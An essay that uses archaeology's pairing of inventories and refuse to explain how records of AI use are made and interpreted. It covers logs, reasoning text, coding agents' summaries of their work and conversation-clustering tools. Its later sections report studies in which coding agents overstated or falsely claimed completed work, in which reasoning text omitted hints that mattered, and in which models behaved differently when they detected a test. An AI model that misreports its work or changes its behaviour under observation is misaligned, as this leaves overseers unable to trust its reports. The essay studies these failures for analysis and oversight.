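Both an inventory and household refuse survive for Thomas Dawson, the Delaware farmer with the fine teapots and hardly any window glass. The inventory, made after his death in 1754, lists no luxury goods and describes all his furniture, barrels and iron pots as "old". But the rubbish in his cellar included an elaborately moulded Staffordshire teapot, cuff links set with imitation gems, and scratch-decorated teacups and saucers that nearly matched.

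The appraisers may have undervalued the good pieces or lumped them in with other things, or they may never have seen them. An inventory records what was in a house on one day, while refuse in a cellar can build up over years. If the moulded teapot broke in 1750, the appraisers couldn't have listed it in 1754. Bedell and Scharfenberger date the finest two pieces to about twenty years before Dawson's death, so both could have broken long before the inventory.

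On other points, the documents fill gaps in the excavated evidence. The inventory lists six pewter plates, but only three of the 405 ceramic vessels from the site were identifiable as table plates, so an archaeologist with only the ceramics might think that the Dawsons seldom ate from plates. A survey map of 1745 shows a malthouse on the property. The excavators found no trace of it, though modern building work had destroyed more than half the site.

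The inventory also names Jenny, an African American whom Dawson held in slavery. Bedell and Scharfenberger describe no object they could connect with her, so without the document we would not know she had lived there.

The inventory and the finds agree about the punch. The inventory lists three punch bowls and 20 gallons of rum, and the finds include a large porcelain bowl and a delftware one that were probably for punch. The written records also happen to identify a guest. When Catherine McClure died in 1744, the appraisers listing her property noted that her black silk bonnet and gloves were "at Thomas Dawson's".

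### How things enter and leave the record

Social scientists had named some of these problems by the 1960s. Araujo and Neijens (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures for media research*, trace the ideas to *Unobtrusive Measures*, a 1966 book by Webb, Campbell and colleagues about studying people without asking them anything. One method was to look at physical traces, either *erosion*, such as the wear on a museum floor or on the pages of a library book, or *accretion*, such as litter. Another was to use archives that people had kept for their own purposes.

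Webb and colleagues warned that archives are subject to *selective deposit*, because only some documents go in, and *selective survival*, because only some of those last. The distinction also applies to refuse, where selective deposit means that some activities leave more residue than others, whatever their importance. Smoking a clay pipe might leave a broken stem, while reading a book leaves nothing.

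Whether refuse survives depends on what happens to it after it is thrown away. At a farm on Whitten Road in Delaware, archaeologists recovered more than 11,200 sherds but only 800 pieces of bone, and could identify the species of just 34. The soil there is acidic, and bone lasts well only in deep deposits where oyster shells and wood ash have neutralised the acid. A family that threw its oyster shells in with its pork bones therefore left better evidence that it ate pork.

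The archaeologist Michael Schiffer wanted his colleagues to study these influences systematically. His article *Archaeological Context and Systemic Context* (1972) follows an object from procurement and manufacture through use and maintenance to discard. He argued that archaeologists had paid too little attention to what people do to the record along the way. Such influences are usually called *formation processes*, a term Schiffer used in the title of his 1987 book. A formation process is anything that adds to, removes or moves residue between the activity and the researcher's study of it. Examples include sharpening a sickle for thirty years and acid in the soil.

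Some formation processes add objects to a site. The cellar of Charles Robinson, a well-to-do farmer near Odessa, contained 46 teapots. They may all have been his, but the town was less than a mile away, and DelDOT wonders whether someone carted a few wagonloads of its rubbish to the farm and dumped them in the cellar. If so, counting the sherds more carefully would not show how many teapots Robinson owned.

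### The discard equation

How long an object lasts affects the refuse in a way that archaeologists can calculate. The *discard equation* is:

items discarded = items in use × time ÷ use-life

An item's use-life is the average time before it breaks or wears out. For example, a household might always have ten mugs and two iron pots, replacing each one when it fails. If mugs last 2 years on average and pots last 40, then over 20 years the household throws away 10 × 20 ÷ 2 = 100 mugs and 2 × 20 ÷ 40 = 1 pot.

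On any given day the house contains five mugs for every pot, but the refuse contains a hundred. The refuse overstates the ratio of mugs to pots twentyfold because a pot lasts twenty times as long as a mug. A careful appraiser would have recorded the correct ratio for that day, but wouldn't have learned that the family discarded five mugs a year.

The effect is even stronger for things that break within weeks. Suppose a smoker keeps three clay pipes at a time and each lasts a month. An appraiser would see three cheap objects, while the yard would collect 720 broken pipes in 20 years. (A log can exaggerate in a similar way, since one person redrafting a letter all evening may send more messages than twenty people who each ask about a delivery.)

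Archaeologists often use the equation in reverse to estimate how long people lived at a site. Varien and Potter (1997), in *Unpacking the Discard Equation*, treat this as a basis for estimating population and how often people moved. Borden (2023) used it to study five settlements in the Potomac valley from before or around the time Europeans arrived. In the example, 100 broken mugs, ten in use and a life of 2 years give an occupation of 20 years. If a mug lasted 3 years instead, the estimate rises to 30. The equation also assumes that the number in use stays the same and that people discard everything where the archaeologist is digging, so a family that takes both iron pots when it moves leaves less refuse than the equation predicts.

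Archaeologists therefore have to get use-lives from somewhere other than the site. Michael Shott measured them by visiting people who still cooked in clay pots. According to the publisher's description of his *Pottery Ethnoarchaeology in the Michoacán Sierra*, he inventoried some 900 vessels in about 25 homes in five Mexican towns over five years. He also checked some of the pots every month for two years, because a yearly visit would miss any that a family had bought and broken in between. Bigger pots lasted longer, but the context of use didn't explain how long pots lasted. An archaeologist can therefore expect large vessels to make up a smaller share of the refuse than they did of the pots in the kitchen. This helps correct counts taken from refuse, though the Mexican figures may not apply to colonial mugs.

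### The Garbage Project

Researchers can't ask Thomas Dawson how often he had company, but they can compare what living people report with what those people throw away. William Rathje, a Maya archaeologist at the University of Arizona, began making this comparison in Tucson in the early 1970s. *From Tikal to Tucson*, a 1981 profile of him, explains that the idea came from a class in which students had to study modern objects. Three of them independently compared the contents of dustbins with stereotypes about Tucson neighbourhoods.

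Rathje's *Garbage Project* turned the exercise into a regular survey. At the city sanitation department's yard, students and professionals sorted bags of household refuse from known neighbourhoods, weighed the contents, and recorded brands, product types and costs. Some of the neighbourhoods were census tracts, small areas used for census statistics, where other social scientists had already interviewed residents. The comparison was in one way better than Bedell's, because both the interviews and the bins measured what people consumed over a period rather than what they owned on one day.

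Drinkers under-reported their alcohol by 40 to 60%. If that range held for everyone, a person who reported six beers would have drunk between 10 and 15. But people who answered for a whole household tended to overstate the food it used by 10 to 30%, which Rathje attributed to a wish to look like a "good provider". Both errors make the person answering look better, so an interviewer could have guessed their direction, but researchers needed the refuse to measure their size.

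In the profile, the three tracts that reported the least beer drinking discarded the most beer cans per household. The interviews recorded how common beer drinking was, while the cans reflected how much beer people drank at home, so a tract with a few heavy drinkers could rank low on the first measure and high on the second even if everyone answered truthfully. The cans also miss beer that people drank in bars. Under-reporting probably explains a good part of the gap, since the project's other results point to it, but three tracts can't show how much.

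For *Recycling*, McGuire (1984) interviewed 73 households from different social and economic groups and analysed how people disposed of newspapers and aluminium cans. Here too, what they said about recycling was inconsistent with what they did with the materials.

Mistaken beliefs about refuse also affected public decisions. An introduction to a reprint of the profile mentions a 1988 newspaper article that blamed fast-food packaging for much of the strain on landfills. In Rathje's data, such packaging made up less than a third of 1% of the trash, while recyclable newspapers made up over 14%. Rathje also complained that expensive plants for recovering materials from waste looked fine on paper, but some were struggling because their designers had not planned for the refuse people actually produced.

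Rathje presented garbage as a source to use alongside interviews. He said the aim was to understand why words and behaviour differed, "not to accuse informants of poor reporting".

His own project showed that refuse needed checking too. Households that knew someone would sort their refuse put out fewer alcohol containers. They may have drunk less during the study or taken the bottles elsewhere. If they had volunteered, they may also have been lighter drinkers to begin with. Refuse is *unobtrusive* evidence (evidence that people don't adjust for an observer) only if people don't expect anyone to look at it. Researchers who test AI models have a related worry, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

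### A building where the bins showed less

Surveys don't always give the lower figure. The managers of a San Diego housing complex for older people on low incomes were worried about how much their residents drank, and suspected that a survey had missed some of it. In response, researchers set up recycling bins on five floors, then checked them twice a week for 55 weeks and took out all the beer, wine and liquor containers. Clapp, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Drinking Behavior Among Low‐Income Older Adults*, call this a "bogus recycling program" because its real purpose was to measure drinking.

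Ohio State University's *Sorting Through Recycling Bins to Learn about Alcohol Use* (2014) describes how researchers collected 3,014 containers. They had to convert these into standard drinks, 14,103 in all, because a full-sized bottle of whisky holds about seventeen drinks and a can of beer only one. The total was slightly lower than the 174 people in the survey had reported. This didn't surprise Clapp, one of the researchers, since residents had probably put some bottles in the ordinary trash or got rid of them in other ways.

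Apart from any bottles that visitors left, the bins could only undercount what the residents drank, so the lower figure doesn't show that the residents had exaggerated. The bins also revealed when people drank, which the surveys had not. The number of containers rose around holidays and after the residents received their social security cheques, and Clapp suggested that prevention programmes concentrate on those times.

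The near agreement on the total is harder to interpret. Webb and colleagues' book encouraged researchers to combine methods, and Araujo and Neijens quote a later writer's reason, that "methods that are fallible in different ways complement each other". In San Diego, however, both methods were likely to undercount. The bins averaged about 256 drinks a week. If the residents had drunk 400 and reported 260, the two totals would still have matched. Wylie and Chapman (2015), in *Material evidence*, describe the principle behind such comparisons as using very different sources as an *independent* basis for checking results, but sources that researchers collect independently can still leave out the same thing.

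Tucson and Delaware are easier in this respect because the errors in their refuse and written records are more often opposite. Appraisers tended to skip cheap things or lump them together, but trash pits fill up with cheap things that break quickly. Families didn't throw away their ploughs and pewter, which appraisers had good reason to list. Neither source is more reliable in every case, but an analyst who knows why each record exists and how long the things in it lasted can often predict which way it will be wrong.

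Inventories and refuse both tend to err by omission, so an item's presence in either is stronger evidence than its absence. A plough in an inventory is good evidence that the household owned one, and a broken wine glass in the cellar is good evidence that somebody there had owned wine glasses. But an inventory with no glasses is weak evidence that the family had none, and a trash pit with no ploughshare is weak evidence that they didn't farm.

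## Which AI records are residue, and which are official accounts?

Usage logs may seem a poor match for refuse, because engineers design logs to record things, while the people who filled Isaac Allerton's trench were not trying to record where he kept his dairy. On this view, the furniture shop's log is closer to a probate inventory than to a trash pit, and an analyst who compares it with the shop's policy is only comparing two official accounts.

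The objection is right about how logs come to exist, but less so about what ends up in them. An appraiser walked through a house and decided, item by item, what to write down. An engineer who sets up logging for the shop decides in advance to save the time, account and text of every message. After that, the software copies whatever customers type, so the landlord's letter goes in although nobody at the shop would have thought to list it. The customer, too, was trying to get a letter, not to describe how people use the assistant.

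The engineer still chooses what to record, and if the software doesn't save whether a customer copied the reply, no analyst can find out later. Some of what customers type is also an account of themselves. Someone who writes "I'm a solicitor" may be one, or may be hoping for a franker answer.

Whether a log counts as residue depends on what we want to learn from it, as with the estate records that list only one chair. The shop's log might store times so that engineers can trace faults. An analyst can use the same times to learn that people worry at midnight about their tenancies.

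### Sorting the records by purpose

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system. That includes messages, the model's reasoning text, tool calls (requests to run another program, such as a search engine or a file editor), their results, and details such as times and error codes. The definition is convenient for analysis, but it groups together records with very different purposes. The table below separates them, adds the documents that companies publish, and orders them all roughly from the most deliberate accounts to the least.

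| Record | Who makes it, and why | How long it tends to last | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and transparency reports | The developer, to inform customers, regulators and the public | Years, since outsiders keep copies | Which risks the company thought about |
| Published usage studies | Developers or outside researchers, to describe use | Years for the study, often less for the conversations behind it | Which uses the researchers had categories for |
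| A model's summary of its work, and its reasoning text | The model, to tell the user what it did or to work towards an answer | About as long as the log, though some products save only a shortened version of the reasoning | Plans the model dropped and results it misread |
| Conversation and tool-call logs | Logging software, so that users can return to a chat and engineers can find faults | Days to years, depending on settings, contracts and law | Uses that nobody planned for |
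| Safety-classifier flags | Software that checks messages against a policy, so that the company can block or review them | Sometimes longer than the conversation itself | Which harmless requests look like forbidden ones |
| By-products: retries, abandoned sessions, token counts, bills, caches, file changes, network records | Users and many different programs, mostly in the course of getting work done, running the service or charging for it | Minutes for some caches, years for bills | Where users gave up, and what the system changed |

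A flag is a judgement about a conversation, so the number of flags depends on the filter as well as on what people asked. Dubois and colleagues built a simple filter that looked for refusals in a cybersecurity test by searching for phrases such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It caught a few but missed refusals that used other words. If the furniture shop switched to a stricter filter in June, its flags might double that month even if customers asked the same things as before.

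By-products are the AI records most like broken crockery. A customer who asks the same question three times and then leaves may not have complained, but the retries suggest that the answers didn't help, although the customer may have left for an unrelated reason. Error messages can be just as revealing. Dubois and colleagues mention a safety test whose error messages exposed a folder name, "benchmark", to the models taking it. The researchers who wrote the test had not meant to reveal that it was a test.

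Changed files can show what users thought of an AI system's work without anyone asking them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with *coding agents*, AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves. Only 59.4% of the agents' code survived into the versions the developers saved. The figure was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, which Baumann and colleagues say could mean that the code was better or that the developers checked it less.

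The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they knew strangers might read them. Like the Tucson households that knew about Rathje's sorters, they may have behaved a little differently. They are also early adopters and may not resemble other users.

### What forensic investigators look for

Investigators of crimes and accidents need to know where traces of an AI system might be. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, compared 20 existing descriptions of how organisations build and run AI systems, then regrouped the steps by the traces that each leaves. They arrived at seven stages:

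- **Governance and quality assurance** leaves policies, audits, test results, monitoring records and backups.
- **Data acquisition** leaves the raw data, access logs and payments to data brokers.
- **Data preparation** leaves half-processed datasets and the programs that processed them.
- **Model development** leaves training settings and saved copies of the unfinished model.
- **Model integration** leaves the software around the model, such as filters on what goes in and comes out.
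- **Deployment** leaves packaged software, hosting agreements and configuration files.
- **Use** leaves inputs, outputs, hidden reasoning, traces of tools, caches, network communication and bills.

The stages have no fixed order, because an investigator should search all of them wherever the suspected crime took place. Copies may also exist in more than one place. A chat can leave traces on the customer's phone as well as on the company's server, and user data that a company has sold may survive with the buyer after the company deletes its own copy. Billing records may be the only evidence left when investigators can't reach the model.

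Staeves and colleagues also judged that established forensic methods can show what actions an AI system took, but that linking those actions to a particular user's input needs new techniques. If the shop's assistant pays out a refund, the payment record shows that it did so. It is much harder to establish whether the customer's pleading, the shop's standing instructions or a sentence hidden in an attached document caused the refund.

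For this reason they advise investigators to begin with governance records, which need no special techniques and often help to date everything else. Deetz similarly started digging next to a commemorative plaque. They tested their list on the public file about a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Most of the 30 AI-related items in the file were policies and procedures, and only a few, such as sensor readings, came from the car's use. A single case that they chose themselves can show that the list is usable, but not that it is complete.

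### What the companies' documents cover

Companies also publish policies more readily than anything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may come from changes to the questions, since 55 were new and several others were stricter.

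The companies averaged 69% on questions about their acceptable use policies but only 25% on questions about usage data. All 13 published which uses they permit and prohibit, but none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. A historian of Plymouth would be in a similar position with the colony's laws and hardly any inventories.

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, told the Index that they lack information on how intensively those customers use the models and for what. The logs belong to the operators. The Index gives a company credit for admitting such a gap and naming who could fill it, so a high score doesn't always mean that the public has learned how people use the model.

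The Index measures whether a company discloses something, but the disclosure can still be inaccurate. It also depends partly on companies' cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. The team compiled six of the 13 reports itself from public sources.

The scores cover models current in May 2025, and disclosure has improved in places since then. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that the public has more information about AI use than ever, but that nobody outside the companies knows how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are. Providers do report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate.

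### Why reasoning text is testimony

A model's written reasoning may help fill these gaps, but it is better treated as *testimony*, a participant's statement about what happened, than as a record of what went on inside the system. An analyst should check it against evidence that the participant did not write. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model generates these steps as text, just as it generates the answer, whereas the software around the model writes a tool-call record when the tool runs.

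Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call reasoning *faithful* if it identifies all the factors that mattered to an answer and correctly describes how they led to it. To test this, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "the answer is C". If the model answers C only when the hint is there, the hint mattered and faithful reasoning should mention it. In tests the paper cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models. Other researchers cited in the paper warn that hint tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is.

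A model can also describe a method that it didn't use. Researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Hard problems seem to make reasoning text more reliable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and other research finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning text to task difficulty. The kind of model matters too. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models trained to reason were substantially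 more faithful than others, though that study tested only one kind of hint.

Reasoning that a model needs in order to solve a problem is partly residue, like the crossings-out on scrap paper. If the model has already settled on an answer, the same sort of text is closer to an account written for a reader. An analyst usually can't tell the two apart from a log, because the hint test requires a second run and the log contains only one. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant, "My landlord has to give me 30 days' notice, doesn't he?" The reasoning text goes through some tenancy rules and arrives at 30 days. The log doesn't show what the answer would have been if the customer hadn't suggested one.

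Barez and colleagues still recommend reading reasoning text to monitor models. If an agent writes that it will delete a failing test, somebody should look at the test. But an analyst who finds no such sentence can't conclude that the test is still there, because the agent may have deleted it without mentioning it.

### An agent's report on its own work

Coding agents usually finish with a summary of what they did, and the developer may read little else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with 355,942 tool calls from the SWE-chat sessions. A summary referred to about one action in eleven. Most of the omissions are probably for brevity, since nobody wants a list of every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further the work departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the summary tended to resemble the plan. Writers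 on colonial farming may have done something similar when they described the November pig slaughter.

Agents' reports of their own work can be wrong as well as incomplete. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported. The reports contained nearly six checkable claims on average, so a report with one unfaithful claim could still be mostly right. One agent reported that a new version of some software was "deployed and healthy", but it had actually checked the health of the previous version.

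Other evidence suggests that outright pretence is much rarer. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and software small coding tasks in which a shortcut would look like finished work. Most did not present a shortcut as finished work in any of 12 runs. The two results are compatible because Parikh counted one kind of false report in small staged tasks, while Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence in real projects.

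Like Rathje's respondents, agents tend to err in their own favour when they report on their work. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, and 69% overstated how much the work had achieved. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could build other agents, the agent claimed completion in all nine unsupported final reports. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they give a reason to trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success.

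A second model can't always reliably check a summary against the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to check whether the log supported the claims in a summary, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model marked 66 as supported and the human coder only 36, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how often the summaries were false.

These studies are also not independent. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat sessions too, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a larger study of 20,574 sessions, took more than a quarter of its material from the same collection.

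### One session, three records

A case in Yang and colleagues' study shows how much an analyst's conclusions depend on which record they read. A developer wanted an agent to update a *pull request*, a proposal to add changes to a shared software project. The changes were on a *branch*, a separate line of work, in a contributor's own copy of the project. New work would appear in the pull request only if the agent sent it to that branch in the contributor's copy.

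The agent's final summary announced "Done". Someone who read only this would think that the pull request was ready.

The tool calls would probably lead an analyst to the same conclusion, with more confidence. The agent had merged the changes, 225 tests had passed, and the agent had sent the result to a repository, the store of a project's files and their history. But it had created a new branch in the main project instead of updating the one in the contributor's copy. To notice the mistake, the analyst would have to compare where the agent sent the work with the branch the pull request was following.

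The repository's history at that moment would have shown a new branch with the merged work and a pull request that still conflicted with the rest of the project. An analyst with only the history might guess that somebody had abandoned an experiment, or that two people were working without talking to each other. The history would not have included the developer's request or the agent's claim of success.

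The developer saw the remaining conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried again, but the pull request did not change. It then found that it had been using the wrong repository and sent the work to the contributor's copy. A final check showed the right changes and no conflicts. Anyone who later looked at the pull request would find it in order, perhaps with a stray branch left in the main project, and would have little reason to suspect that an earlier "Done" was false.

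The conversation preserves both the false claim and the complaint, but counting its messages to measure use would overstate demand for the agent's help. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, users took another 4.3 turns on average to deal with a faulty report.

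## How are millions of logs turned into a description of use?

An analyst can work out what happened in one coding session by reading its log alongside the repository's history. No one can do this for a million sessions, so a program or another language model has to do most of the reading. The analyst's choices about how it reads the logs shape the resulting description.

### Seven steps, some of them familiar from digging

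Dubois and colleagues, from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several research groups, arrange these choices into seven steps. In their running example, a model had scored unexpectedly badly on a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and they wanted to know whether the test had worked as intended.

Analysts first establish the purpose of the analysis and how the logs were produced. For a chatbot, the relevant details include its standing instructions, any safety filters and whether users knew they were being recorded. These details are the equivalent of context in archaeology, and they are much easier to write down at the time than to reconstruct later.

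The second step is to put the logs into a database with consistent labels. Archaeologists do the same when they bag and label their finds, and Hutchins relied on such labels at Parting Ways. Cleaning the data can destroy evidence. Dubois and colleagues dropped incomplete runs, which makes sense for a test. But if the furniture shop dropped every conversation a customer had abandoned, it would lose many of the cases in which its assistant was no help.

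Someone must then read a sample of the logs, a step people are often tempted to rush or skip. Reading a sample shows what the logs contain before the full analysis, much as an archaeologist's test pits show what is in the ground before a full excavation. The guide recommends sampling conversations of different lengths and taking extra from rare but important groups, such as people in a mental health crisis. The analyst must correct for this oversampling before reporting how common those conversations are.

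Reading the cybersecurity logs this way, the researchers found models that called a task too dangerous or stopped halfway. They could then take the fourth step and ask a narrower question, whether refusals caused the failures. Deetz also changed his question, though with less planning, when he was digging for traces of the Pilgrims and found privies.

The fifth step is to build a *scanner*, an automated method for finding a pattern in logs. Because keyword searches had missed too many refusals, the researchers asked a language model to sort each transcript into one of four classes, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They gave it whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later. Written definitions help keep the sorting consistent, as they do for people sorting sherds into trays. Analysts can also rerun a scanner on the same logs for as long as the company keeps them,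 which is a big advantage over digging, since digging destroys a site.

Validation, the sixth step, compares the scanner's labels with human ones. The refusal scanner's labels matched the researcher's on 99.0% of 400 samples. One person did the labelling because refusal is fairly easy to recognise. For something like tone or harmfulness, the guide recommends several people who can't see the scanner's labels. Dated gravestones and sealed pits gave archaeologists a comparable check on their methods.

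The validation also showed that the definitions missed cases in which some models gave up and claimed that the task was impossible. The researchers added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same human labels again. The second comparison is likely to overstate the scanner's accuracy because those labels had already helped to improve it, so a fresh set would be a harder test.

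Finally, the analyst uses the results to flag cases for action or to study patterns. For research, Dubois and colleagues advise comparing the results with a baseline and checking them against a second signal, much as Deetz checked Allerton's pipe stems against the pottery. Flagging has no real counterpart in archaeology, because archaeologists can't intervene in the past behavior they study.

### How Clio groups conversations

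The cybersecurity researchers wanted to explain low scores. A company studying how people use its chatbot may have no such specific question, and may not know which uses to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose, which uses versions of the company's own model, Claude, to summarise and group conversations with Claude.

They illustrate the process with an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user typed a question about which of several issues the American colonists did not have with England, followed by "(1 Point)".

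Clio first extracts *facets*, or attributes, from each conversation. A program can count the turns, but identifying what the user is asking for requires a model. The model describes the request in at most two sentences and leaves out names. In this case, it described a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies and England.

A second model converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio then groups the lists using *k-means*. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the program places that many centres among the lists. It assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

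Claude names each group after reading 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the name distinguishes the group from similar ones. The colonists' question ended up in a group about answering or creating multiple-choice questions on history and politics.

Clio can produce thousands of such groups, so it arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader headings, merges duplicates, assigns each group to a heading and then renames the headings to fit what they contain. At the top level, the question came under academic writing, research and educational content.

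Every label is defensible, but "(1 Point)" suggests that the user copied the question from a graded quiz. The first summary omitted this detail, so no later stage could use it. A reader of the top-level heading would not learn that some of this "educational content" might be cheating.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), which tests Clio's privacy protections, leaves out the hierarchy because the hierarchy mainly improves the interface. It matters more in a published description of use, because its top-level headings are what most readers see. In another WildChat example, a question about when a player's crew should enter ranked matches in a Roblox game fell under "competitive gaming and sports business strategies" at the next level up.

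Running Clio is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

### How well did it work?

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about subjects such as drug manufacture and academic cheating. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's evasiveness, which may also have made the artificial conversations worse.

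The 94% is weaker evidence that Clio can discover topics. Clio formed the small groups by itself, but the researchers gave it the 20 correct headings and asked it to match the groups to them. When Clio had to invent the headings too, the researchers judged by eye that the results were sensible, but found many questions about geopolitics under a heading that combined complex topics with fixing technology. The topics were also broad, averaging nearly a thousand conversations each, so the test can't show whether Clio would find a use that occurred ten times. Models from the same family both wrote the conversations and sorted them.

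Staff also checked the stages on real data. They read 200 conversations, half of which the company's safety software had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations about several things sometimes left out requests. These summaries tended to focus on any harmful requests. About 3% of the conversations in an average group did not clearly belong there.

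These tests used 2024 models, and newer ones probably summarise better. The tool, now called Anthropic Insights, has also changed. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside groups have each used it on roughly 250,000 conversations. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers all of them for every conversation. The tool groups the open-ended answers by similarity, as Clio did, and counts the multiple-choice and numerical ones.

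Sampling has also become more regular. In its June report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) replaced the seven-day samples of earlier reports with conversations sampled from every day. The earlier results depended heavily on which week was chosen. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week would have overstated how much people usually use Claude for tax.

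*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool from Google that adds *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. In a Google study that applied the tool to requests for images, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a version without that protection. This is weaker evidence than a test against known topics, because people can prefer a summary that is no more accurate.

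### Fixed categories and emerging ones

An analyst can write the categories beforehand or let them emerge from the data, and either choice can hide a use that nobody expected.

Suppose the furniture shop sorts its log into orders, deliveries, returns and complaints. The model has to put the midnight letter to the landlord in one of these categories, and "complaints" is the closest fit. If many customers start asking for such letters, the shop will see complaints rise and may look for a fault in its sofas.

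Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers about asking a model questions that don't apply to every conversation. If the question is how each user feels about running, the model might record someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking it, on the assumption that readers prefer to sit. The problem is worse for questions about harm. A model that has to find something wrong with every conversation will do so, however small the fault, and the totals will exaggerate how often things go wrong.

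An "other" or "nothing notable" option helps if somebody reads the conversations put there. If 6% of the shop's conversations went into "other", the shop could not know from that figure alone that half of those were about landlords.

Categories that emerge from the logs avoid the company's assumptions about what users want. They helped Anthropic find many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that judged them one at a time would have passed them all. Staff investigated only because the conversations were similar, and concluded that the accounts were working together.

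K-means assigns every conversation to a group, whether it fits or not. Two dozen letters to landlords among 100,000 conversations would probably not get their own group. They might join a much larger one called "Draft polite formal letters". That name would be accurate, but a reader could not tell from it that the group included letters to landlords. More groups would help, but someone would then have to look through thousands of names, and Clio discards groups below a minimum size to protect privacy.

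The analyst also influences the categories by choosing what the model summarises. The landlord letters will lie near other letters if the model summarises the task, but near questions about rent and deposits if it summarises the subject.

Even with the same question, the groups can change from one run to the next. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) ran k-means ten times on the same online comments, with different random starting points. The average similarity between runs was 0.741, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means a match no better than chance. Even after the 21 groups were merged into a few broader ones, only 82.8% of assignments matched between runs on average. These were comments about climate change, not AI logs, but the grouping method is the same. If a category grew from 4% to 5% of use between two separate runs, the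 growth might come from the different starting points.

Fixed categories are better than emergent ones for following a use over time. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude the same questions about each transcript, including whether the use was for work, education or personal life. A sensible procedure would be to group the transcripts without preset categories, read the unusual groups, and then write fixed categories that include them.

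### Five per cent or eighty-four?

Once the conversations are in categories, a percentage still depends on the *unit of count*, meaning what it is a percentage of. Imagine a chatbot with 1,000 users. In one week, 950 of them send 4 messages each and 50 role-players send 400 each:

ordinary messages = 950 × 4 = 3,800

role-play messages = 50 × 400 = 20,000

Role-players are 5% of users but send 20,000 of the 23,800 messages, or 84%. An analyst could accurately describe role-play as a niche interest or as the chatbot's main use, depending on whether they count users or messages.

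Counting conversations gives a third figure for role-play's share. Suppose each ordinary user has two conversations of two messages each, and each role-player has four conversations of 100 messages each. There are then 1,900 ordinary conversations and 200 role-play ones, so role-play makes up 9.5% of conversations.

How an analyst draws a sample can change the unit without anyone mentioning it. For their list of the most common uses, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random, so long and short ones counted equally. For their comparison of languages, they drew random replies from Claude and then kept one copy of each conversation. Under this second method, a conversation with a hundred replies is much more likely to be selected than one with two. In the imaginary chatbot, if each message gets one reply and the analyst draws 1% of the replies, role-play will make up about 77% of the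 conversations in the sample, and the analyst would still describe this as a percentage of conversations.

Archaeologists face the same problem with sherds and plates, and with the mugs and pots in the discard equation. A log analyst has one advantage, because the log usually records which account sent each message.

Agents have made messages a worse unit for measuring use. Anthropic's June report found that conversations producing a blog post or article had a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products and Cowork, an agent for office work, and a median of one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. Counting users' messages would give the chat version 13 times the weight for the same kind of result.

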